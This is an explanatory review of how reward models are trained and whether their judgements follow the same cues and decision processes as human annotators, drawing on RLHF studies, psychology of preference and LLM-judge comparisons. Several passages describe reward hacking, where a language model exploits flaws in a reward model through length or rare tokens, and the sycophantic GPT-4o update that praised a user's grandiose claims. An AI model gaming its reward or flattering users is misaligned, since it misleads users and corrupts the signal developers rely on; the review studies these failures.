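# Do reward models judge the way people do? Evidence on their internal decision processes

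## Reward models and the claim to be tested

A reward model is a neural network that learns from recorded human choices to predict which of two AI responses people would prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges because a language model may generate millions of responses during training, far more than anyone could pay people to read. They pay for a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model on the reward model's scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI described it as crucial to the success of the first ChatGPT.

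A reward model can match people's choices on a different basis, so agreement alone doesn't show that it judges the way they do. For example, a person comparing two responses may pick one because its facts are right, while the model gives the same response a higher score because it is longer.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads both responses and records a choice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an early interface at Anthropic in which annotators talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose training method became standard, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts and had annotators rank between four and nine responses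 to each, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs.

Much of what the annotator thought never reaches the reward model. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The label also omits the annotator's reasons, so two annotators who choose the same response, one for its accuracy and one for its tone, contribute identical data. The label doesn't show that the preferred response is correct either, since both may be wrong and one merely less so.

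The human judgments in this comparison are also less natural than the phrase "human preferences" suggests, because the companies that buy the data write long instructions for annotators, with priorities and rules for awkward cases. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own values. A test of whether a reward model decides as people do therefore has to specify which people it means and what instructions they were given.

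Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. The language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers at each one, called the hidden state, which it would normally use to predict the next token. Developers add a small layer that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give a single number, the score. The vector of these weights is called the reward direction.

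The scores become predictions through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

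Suppose response A scores 2.3 and response B scores 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose A three times out of four. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding 100 to both scores would not change it, and a score has no meaning by itself.

Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is about 0.29 if the annotator chose A and about 1.39 if the annotator chose B, so a confident wrong prediction produces a loss several times larger than a confident right one. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, because with further passes the model tends to fit the quirks of particular pairs.

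The network scores each response separately, and the scores are subtracted afterwards, whereas the annotator sees both responses and can check one against the other. The loss depends only on the two scores and the label, so any internal computation that produces the same score differences gives the same loss. Training therefore pushes the network to judge as people do only to the extent that this is the easiest way to predict the labels.

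### How the scores train another model

Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches or more. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

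average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two models' output probabilities have become, and β sets how much that difference costs. Reward models have simpler uses as well. A developer can generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or use the best ones as examples for further training.

A generative reward model writes out reasons in ordinary language and then gives a verdict. Some are general language models that developers prompt to evaluate responses, known as LLM judges. In a well-known prompt for MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models, researchers asked the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the length and order of the responses. Other generative reward models are trained specifically to judge. The chip maker NVIDIA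 trained one for its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), using reinforcement learning on human preference data and synthetic safety examples. The reward depended on how closely the predicted ranking and helpfulness scores matched the labelled ones, and on correct formatting. The written reasons could help the model reach a good verdict, but the reward did not measure whether they accurately described how the model reached it.

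The *Nemotron 3 Nano* report cites three studies from 2025 for the view that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, while Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard evaluations. Both could be right, since a model can score lower on a fixed set of pairs and still hold up better on new kinds of text. Generative models are attractive for studying how reward models reach their verdicts because they give reasons that people can read, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

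This training no longer relies on human preferences alone. Where software can check an answer, as with a maths problem whose result is known, developers reward the language model for passing the check and need no reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists trained reward models, rule-based checks and LLM judges as alternative sources of reward, and assigns trained reward models to preferences that are hard to write down as rules. The recipe for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) roughly follows that division. It begins with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then moves to software engineering, and has a separate later RLHF stage meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction. AI models also now do much of the preference labelling, at less than a cent per comparison, while a human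 comparison costs a dollar or more. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias.

### What the usual test measures

Researchers mostly evaluate a reward model by its outcome accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which its choice matches the label. Random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the first broad benchmark of this kind, groups pairs into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, adds some older datasets at half weight, and averages the results.

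An average score can hide large differences between easy and hard pairs. Wang and colleagues report that a Bradley–Terry model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 83.6 overall, but chose correctly on 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs and only 65.1% of the difficult ones. These figures fit at least two explanations. The model may have relied on properties that separate good responses from bad in easy pairs but not in hard ones, or the hard pairs may require knowledge that a small model lacks.

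Models with similar total scores can also make different errors. Wang and colleagues' own model scored 89.0, almost level with the 89.3 of an NVIDIA reward model about forty times its size, but it scored ten points lower on difficult chat and higher on reasoning. Two models that fail on different pairs are presumably not computing the same thing. Even two models that make the same choice on every pair, though, could differ entirely in how they make it.

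Newer benchmarks narrow the gap somewhat. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models and their uses, describes RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content and robustness to differences in style. Another benchmark, PPE, goes beyond pairs of responses and measures the quality of language models trained on the reward model's scores. Both are better tests of outcome, but they still don't test how a reward model reaches its scores.

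### Why the route matters

Training a language model on a reward model's scores changes the responses that the reward model has to judge, so high accuracy on a fixed test set may not be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer response is the better one in 80% of the pairs in a test set. A reward model that only counted words would score a respectable 80%. But the easiest way for a language model to raise its scores would be to write more, and quality need not improve. Length tracked quality in the test set because none of those responses had been written to earn a high score from a word counter. Training on the scores breaks that link, and a shortcut that gave the wrong answer in one of every five test pairs comes to shape every response.

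Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking to stress that the language model has exploited a flaw in the reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In over-optimization, the language model's scores improve on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score does not fully measure what developers wanted. His examples include long, confident responses that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training.

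A 2022 experiment from Anthropic shows the effect without identifying the shortcut. Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model on the scores of one reward model and used the other only for evaluation. At first both scores rose together, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The two had been trained on the same kind of data, so the late gains must have come largely from peculiarities of the first. The comparison would have missed any fault that both models had picked up from their data.

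The penalty for straying from the starting model slows this process. Lambert considers the underlying problem unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned approximation. Knowing which properties of a response determine the score would at least let developers identify a shortcut before the language model learns to exploit it.

A reward model that judged the way people do would avoid the shortcuts that people do not take, but it could still reward bad behaviour. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy, and he attributes sycophancy partly to people themselves. If annotators enjoy being agreed with, a reward model that copied their decision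 process perfectly would reward flattery too.

### The claim as first stated

In a June 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues objected that ordinary reward models are black boxes and proposed making them interpretable, so that a person could see why a response received its score. One benefit they listed was that people could then verify whether reward models have "similar internal decision processes to humans". They expected such checks to make reward models, and the language models trained on them, more reliable.

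In their example, 40% of a response's high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A person who sees this breakdown can tell that the model may be favouring long responses just for their length. If the model is also steerable, the developer can adjust the mixture so that the whole score comes from helpfulness.

This is a good argument for looking inside reward models, but a weaker one about whether they judge as people do, because the example includes no people. A 60% share for length looks wrong because nobody thinks length should matter that much, regardless of how annotators actually decide. Testing whether the model decides as annotators do would require the same breakdown for them, and length might sway them a good deal too. The paper's abstract states a more modest aim, that the internal decision processes should be "consistent with human preferences", which a model could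 achieve without deciding the way any person does.

Wang and colleagues then built ArmoRM, a reward model that rates named qualities such as honesty and verbosity before combining them into one score. They evaluated it by its accuracy on RewardBench. They did not compare it with how annotators reach their choices, so the claim about decision processes was a reason for the work, not one of its findings.

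A year later, Wu still lists the interpretability of reward models as an open challenge and gives the same reason for pursuing it, that people should be able to inspect and verify the internal decision process. He credits ArmoRM with progress but notes that it can explain a score only in terms of the qualities its designers chose beforehand. Generative reward models are not limited in this way, since they can put any reason into words. Wu asks for further work on the consistency, reliability and faithfulness of their written rationales, where faithfulness means that the stated reasons are the ones that actually produced the choice.

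## What would count as a similar decision process

Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to check whether reward models decide in a similar way to humans, but they did not define "similar". It could mean anything from picking the same responses to reaching each choice through the same steps, and evidence for one kind of similarity may have little bearing on another.

### Four claims of rising strength

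A cue is a property of a response that may influence a judgement, such as its length, accuracy or tone. For example, an annotator and a reward model might compare two responses to a prompt about the safe dose of a painkiller. Response A gives the right dose in two plain sentences, while response B gives a wrong dose in two friendly paragraphs. The annotator and the model both pick A. Saying that they decided similarly could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

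| Claim | What has to match | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same choices | Which response wins each pair | The model disagrees with people clearly more often than people disagree with one another |
| Same cue weights | How strongly a difference in each cue moves the choice, with the other measured cues held fixed | Making a response longer, and changing nothing else, raises its chances with the model but not with people |
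| Same intermediate judgements, combined in the same way | What the judge works out before choosing, and the rule that turns it into a choice | A false statement rules a response out for people, while in the model a friendly tone can make up for it |
| Same causal steps | Which judgement produces which result | Changing the model's internal estimate of accuracy leaves its choice as it was, while changing an annotator's belief about accuracy reverses theirs |

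Researchers can test the claims about choices and cue weights from behaviour alone. Cue weights can reasonably describe people as well as models. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which a weighted sum of cues fitted human judgements quite well, although even experienced people weighted the same cues differently and were often inconsistent. But a good fit doesn't show that a person or a network actually adds up weighted cues.

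Two judges with the same average weights can also combine their judgements by different rules. One might take off a few points for each false statement, while the other rejects any response that contains one and compares the rest on tone. They could make the same choices on ordinary pairs but would disagree about a charming response with one small error.

A model's internal activity may also contain a good estimate of accuracy that has no effect on the score. To show that the estimate affects the score, researchers have to change it and see whether the score changes. Formal tests of causal structure exist for doing this in networks. With people, researchers can usually change only what a person reads or believes, so the evidence about people will be less direct.

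In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. Two calculators with identical chips might multiply by different methods, and the same method might run on different chips.

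Matching choices belong to the computational level. Agreement on a test set is only partial evidence of a match at that level, because two judges can agree on the sampled pairs but disagree on others. Cue weights describe the same input-output relation in more detail. Intermediate judgements and causal steps belong to the algorithmic level. None of the four claims concerns the implementational level, so a reward model could satisfy them all while having nothing physically in common with a brain.

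### Why matching choices do not settle the process

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of responses, and in 900 of them the more accurate response is also the longer one. A judge that always picks the more accurate response will make the same choice as a judge that always picks the longer one on 90% of the pairs.

Now suppose that annotators pick the more accurate response 75% of the time, whether or not it is longer. The accuracy judge matches their labels on 750 pairs. The length judge matches them on 675 of the 900 pairs where the accurate response is longer, and on 25 of the other 100, for a total of 700. The judges' outcome accuracies are therefore 75% and 70%, and a developer could easily attribute the gap to a smaller model or noisier training data.

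Training a language model on the scores may then remove the link between length and accuracy, so that the accurate response is longer only half the time. In that case, the length judge's outcome accuracy falls to 50%, while the accuracy judge's stays at 75%.

The choices give information about the process only in the 100 pairs where the two judges differ. On those pairs, the annotators agree with the accuracy judge 75 times and with the length judge 25 times. Ordinary preference data may contain few such pairs, or none if two cues always go together. Ruling out length also would not prove that a model judges accuracy, since it might rely on another cue that goes with accuracy in those 100 pairs.

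Trained reward models can differ in a similar way. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained several on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, each labelled by four annotators. A standard Bradley–Terry model matched annotators' choices 66.3% of the time. A model that predicts both the average reward for each response and how much that reward varies between people matched them 66.4% of the time.

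The researchers then measured how well each model identified the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. For the standard model, they treated a small gap between its two scores as a sign of disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard model scored 0.458 and the other model 0.615, a difference that outcome accuracy did not reveal.

### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so a model that judged exactly like a person would not match every label. The model's similarity to people should instead be compared with the similarity between two people on the same measure, known as the human ceiling. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *AltRA-Test* that nobody can tell whether a model's agreement with a majority vote is good or poor without knowing how far individual annotators also fall short of a perfect score.

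In the 1,000-pair example, if two annotators each independently pick the accurate response 75% of the time, they both pick it on 56.25% of pairs and both pick the other response on 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. The accuracy judge agrees with each of them on 75%. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, because it lacks their noise.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for this reason, and a score above it doesn't establish a similar process. The length judge also scores above it, at 70%.

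The same comparison applies to the stronger claims. If a reward model gives length twice the weight that one annotator does, this means little until researchers know how much two annotators' weights usually differ.

### Whose decision process?

In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

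To find out why, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was verbosity, found in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of pairs, respectively, and prompts with more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses were a cause in only 14% and 24%.

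Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than carelessness. That seems right, but the researchers assigned these causes from their own reading of the pairs and agreed with one another only moderately.

If they are right, the average process may not be one that any individual uses. Suppose half the annotators want detail and half want brevity, to the same degree. Their average weight for length is zero, so a reward model that ignored length would match the average but none of the annotators. Similarly, the 75% in the earlier example could mean that every annotator mildly prefers accuracy, or that three in four always choose the accurate response and the rest never do.

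Annotators may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference.

Standard reward models' scores mostly don't reflect these disagreements among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the models preferred one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when they were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority label. LLM judges showed a similar pattern. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the contested MultiPref pairs and in 73.1% of those where annotators agreed on a preference.

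### Could a model pass as one more annotator?

Some researchers deal with human disagreement by testing whether a model could replace one person in a group. They have mostly tried this with general language models prompted to act as judges, not with reward models that give a single score.

He and colleagues call their version a "Statistical Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its outward behaviour and not its inner workings. They replaced one person's labels at a time with those of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured how much agreement within the group changed. To pass, the model had to keep the change within a margin based on the difference between two groups of people. On film ratings, average agreement was 0.199 both with and without the model, and the model passed.

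People rate films after watching them. The model had a list of films and an instruction to rate them as an average viewer would. He et al. suggest that it succeeded because its training text included a lot of writing about films. Whatever the mechanism, its ratings fitted in with people's even though it had not watched the films.

On a second task, rating the truth of politicians' statements, the model failed, although the average agreement again hardly changed (0.098 without the model, 0.100 with it). Humans agreed so little that even random labels lowered the figure only to 0.090. This kind of test is not very informative when people barely agree with each other.

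Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out each annotator in turn and test whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it wins against at least half the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None of the six models passed on the dataset closest to reward modelling, a set of comparisons between two conversations from MT-Bench, but that set had only 120 comparisons and three experts.

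Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, the judge with the best possible score on this test is one that always predicts the majority vote. This limits what passing can show, because no annotator decides by working out what most of the others will say. The best-scoring judge would therefore probably use a different process from every person in the group.

Omar and colleagues draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check that disagreement does not rise by more than about 10%. The same people don't have to label every item, so the test can be used on typical preference data. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with the default prompt. In 49 of those 71, agreement was higher with the model's label included than among the humans alone. On MultiPref, replacing one of the three human labels with one from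 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33.

In a simulation by Omar and colleagues, a model giving random labels often passed when human agreement was close to zero, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. They also acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with people. For example, if annotators and the model both favour long responses, the model can still pass, whatever its reason for favouring them.

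A model can also pass the test overall but fail it within some groups of people. In a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when compared with all the annotators together. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

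### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists doubt the assumption behind the comparison so far, which is that each person has a preference and the annotation task records it. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, so logically equivalent ways of asking can produce different answers.

In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets, each worth nine chips on average. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise a loss of 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise a loss of 5. About half the players chose the first, safer bet. When players later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

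Slovic explains such reversals by a change in how people weight the cues. People focus more on the payoffs when setting a price and give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing. A study that recorded what people looked at on a screen supports this explanation. Those whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

The effect also appears without gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. Slovic and his co-workers suggested that people tend to choose by the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, whereas matching two options forces them to weigh one attribute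 against another.

Preference datasets differ in how they ask people to judge responses. MultiPref annotators compared two responses directly, while HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and researchers derived the preference from the difference. If the way of asking matters for AI responses as it does for bets, the same person could weigh cues differently in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2. A reward model might then match people's decision process under one procedure but not the other.

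The size of the effect for AI responses remains uncertain, because most of Slovic's evidence concerns gambles, delayed payments and public programmes. He also reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators repeat their task many times but presumably face few such penalties.

Other research suggests that these findings apply beyond the casino. Simon (2008) says people are often unsure of their preferences and liable to change them while deciding. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic say people use whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray". In experiments on choice blindness, people give reasons for choices they did not make.

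Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to preference data. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but expect less stable preferences mainly on questions of value, such as whether a response is harmful. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The human standard therefore depended on which annotators were included, though this result doesn't show which verdict was right.

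Developers can also deliberately change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people to follow a chosen model of preference moved their choices towards that model, as did rewording the question, although the effect of rewording varied between tasks. A closer match between people and a model may therefore mean that the people have changed.

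### Whether similarity is the right goal

A similar decision process is desirable mainly because it should help a reward model generalise. If the model relies on what people rely on, it should judge the new responses that training produces roughly as they would, as the accuracy judge did when length was no longer correlated with accuracy. Its mistakes would also be ones that people make, so they might be easier to foresee. This is plausible, but it assumes that people's decision process stays much the same on new kinds of text, and the research on constructed preferences gives some reason to doubt that.

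A faithful copy of how annotators decide would include influences that a reward model should not learn. Annotators take shortcuts, such as skipping parts of what they are supposed to read, and may reward flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some choices vary with the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

Annotators' considered judgement may be a better standard, meaning what they would prefer after reading everything, checking the facts and having time to reconsider. Slovic offers some support for this, arguing that when the right choice is not obvious, a good decision depends on a process that is transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He quotes earlier work recommending that people who measure such values act as "architects", who help build a defensible answer, instead of "archaeologists", who uncover one that already exists.

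However, ordinary preference data doesn't record considered judgement, and someone has to decide how much checking and reflection is enough. More care also wouldn't make everyone agree. If verbosity and formatting cause much of the disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues found, two people could study the same pair of responses carefully and still prefer different lengths.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly to treating expressed preferences as the target. Interacting with an AI system helps shape what people want, so the system can win approval by changing their preferences as well as by satisfying them. A reward model that copied people's decision process exactly would score both the same.

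These objections count against similarity as the final goal, but comparing reward models with people still helps find the source of a fault. If annotators give length as much weight as the reward model does, the problem lies in the labels, and developers need clearer instructions or more careful annotators. If the model gives length much more weight than annotators do, it has learned a shortcut that they did not use, and developers need pairs in which the better response is not the longer one.

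## Weights recovered from recorded choices

Researchers can use a judge's choices to infer how the judge weighs different cues. Psychologists developed methods for this long before reward models existed, partly because people often can't say accurately how they reached a judgement.

One starting point was the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955. It assumes that a judge can't observe the quality being judged directly and has to infer it from cues. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose of a painkiller, for example, may judge a response's accuracy by its exact figures and confident tone.

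A method called policy capturing then estimates how much each cue counts. The researcher records many choices by one judge, measures the cues in every option, and finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For pairs of responses, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ wₖ·Δcₖ)

Here Δcₖ is the amount of cue k in response A minus the amount in response B, wₖ is the weight of that cue, and Σ sums over all the cues. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of cues in place of the score.

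Suppose a researcher compares pairs of responses on accuracy, length and friendly tone, and records each difference as 1, 0 or −1. A person has weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model has weights of 2.4, 0.6 and 1.2. In one pair, response A is more accurate, response B is longer, and their tone is equally friendly. The weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 for the person, who therefore picks A 71% of the time, and 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 for the model, which picks A 86% of the time.

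The model gives every cue, including length, twice the weight the person does, so both weigh the cues in the same proportions, 4 to 1 to 2. The larger weights mean only that the model's choices follow those proportions more consistently. Researchers should therefore compare the ratios of weights, not their sizes. An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so any inconsistency in its choices comes from cues the researcher didn't measure.

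### What people say they value and what they reward

People's stated priorities can be a misleading guide to the weights they use, although asking for them is easier than inferring weights from choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared stated priorities with ratings of actual answers in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, then talked with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 rated answers and includes no reward models or LLM judges.

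Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven stood in for qualities in the survey; similarity to the prompt, for example, stood in for helpfulness. The other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the features to the ratings, comparing only answers to the same prompt.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the prompt and 1.58 for coherence. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14 points. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

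Individual people's priorities also did little to predict their weights. Those who rated a quality as especially important gave its stand-in only 0.09 points more weight on average, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the stand-ins were crude, so this doesn't prove that people lack insight into their own preferences. The stand-in for factual accuracy, a count of numbers and capitalised words, was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. When Chen and colleagues used other participants' impressions of each model instead, the average rose to 0.85 points. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight.

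People also seem to differ a lot in how much weight they give length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven would rate longer answers lower. A reward model could therefore give length much more or less weight than the average person does and still fall within the human range.

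Comparing a model with one particular person would take far more data. Participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average.

### Decision trees for people and LLM judges

In a January 2025 blog post, Min Li compared people and language models on the same response pairs from HelpSteer2, using decision trees instead of weights. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether response A's correctness rating is at least a point higher than B's. An algorithm starts with the question that best separates the pairs where the judge chose A from those where the judge chose B, then repeats this within each branch. Li limited the trees to three levels of questions.

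The questions in the trees were based on annotators' ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li asked 34 general language models to choose between the responses in 2,448 pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and excluded models whose choices depended too heavily on the order. The tree for people started with helpfulness, followed by correctness and then coherence. The tree for OpenAI's GPT-4o had the same structure, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, started with verbosity.

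The trees don't fully support Li's conclusion that the leading models closely mirror human decision-making. The helpfulness rating is itself an overall judgment, so a tree that begins with it mostly shows that the judge picks whichever response annotators thought better overall.

The ratings also came from annotators, so they don't show how the models represented the responses. Llama-3.1-8B may favour verbosity itself, or it may be unable to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones and rely on a feature that is easier to detect.

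All the models in this comparison were LLM judges. Li also retrained part of a reward model to predict the five ratings and built a tree from its predictions. But Li fitted that tree to human choices, so it doesn't describe how the original reward model chose.

### Separating perception from priorities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity about Llama by asking judges about individual qualities as well as the overall winner. It uses "perception" for how a judge compares two responses on one quality, and "prioritization" for how much that quality affects the judge's choice. All 21 judges were LLM judges, and the data were 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources.

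For each pair, every judge picked a winner and also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, once with the responses in each order. In the main analysis, they kept an answer only if the judge named the same response both times.

Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. Two judges who picked different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for two who picked the same winner. For one pair of responses about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all found the same response more specific.

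These figures probably overstate how much judges' perceptions agree. The 85.9% covers only the comparisons where both judges gave a stable answer, about a fifth of the total. When Cao and colleagues used one reading of each attribute instead, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% and 76.7%). Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, on which judges who picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time.

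The judges' priorities also differed. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to each judge's choices with the same kind of formula as above. The weights were reproducible, with a reliability of at least 0.91 out of 1 between two halves of a judge's data, but weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. When the researchers gave every judge the same attribute readings, taken from the majority, the correlation was 0.575, so differences in perception can't fully explain the differences in weights. One of Google's Gemma models gave empathy more weight than correctness.

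To compare individual weights, the researchers divided each judge's weights by their average size. In the earlier example, this would make the person's and the model's weights identical.

*JudgeProfile* offers only indirect evidence about people, because Cao and colleagues didn't fit weights to people's choices. Seven people judged 23 selected pairs and showed a similar pattern of agreeing on attributes but not on winners.

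The researchers fitted weights to the labels that came with the datasets. Applying these weights to the judges' existing attribute answers raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. For the four judges examined more closely, the similarity between each judge's own weights and the label weights ranged from 51% to 70%, where 100% means identical proportions. Only nine of the 17 datasets have human labels, so the similarity scores don't cleanly measure how much the judges differ from people.

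### Reward models and developers judging code

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, recovered weights for both people and reward models from the same pairs of AI-written code. They tested 11 LLM judges and two reward models that output scores, PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B. The human choices came from developers who had picked between the two pieces of code while using automatic completion, chat or an editing tool, with about 500 pairs for each setting.

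For each setting, Mittal and colleagues assembled ten criteria from engineers' comments and from differences a language model had identified. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then marked which response did better on each criterion. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the developers' choices and a separate set to each judge's, and found 35 statistically detectable gaps between a judge and the developers.

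In code completion, both reward models gave more weight than developers did to code that works as intended, GRM-Gemma-2B by 0.69 and PairRM by 0.67. GRM-Gemma-2B also gave 0.72 less weight than developers did to explicit, clear code. GPT-5, one of the LLM judges, differed from developers in the same two ways as GRM-Gemma-2B, but by less.

Mittal and colleagues subtracted the raw weights and describe no adjustment for consistency, so some of the 35 gaps may reflect differences in consistency rather than priorities. But if developers value both clarity and working code, a judge that differed from them only in being more consistent would have larger weights on both. GRM-Gemma-2B's weight was smaller than theirs on one and larger on the other, which suggests that its priorities differed.

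Even so, this is a weak test of whether reward models weigh cues as people do. The two reward models matched between 46% and 61% of developers' choices, where guessing would match 50%, so they did not reliably make the same choices, which is a less demanding test than weighing cues the same way. Both models are small and predate the datasets of developers' choices, so they were trained on other preference data. Their limits of 2,048 and 3,000 tokens also cut off part of some longer inputs.

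In chat, neither reward model had a detectable gap on any criterion. With only about 500 pairs, this could easily be due to imprecise estimates.

### What a recovered weight can mean

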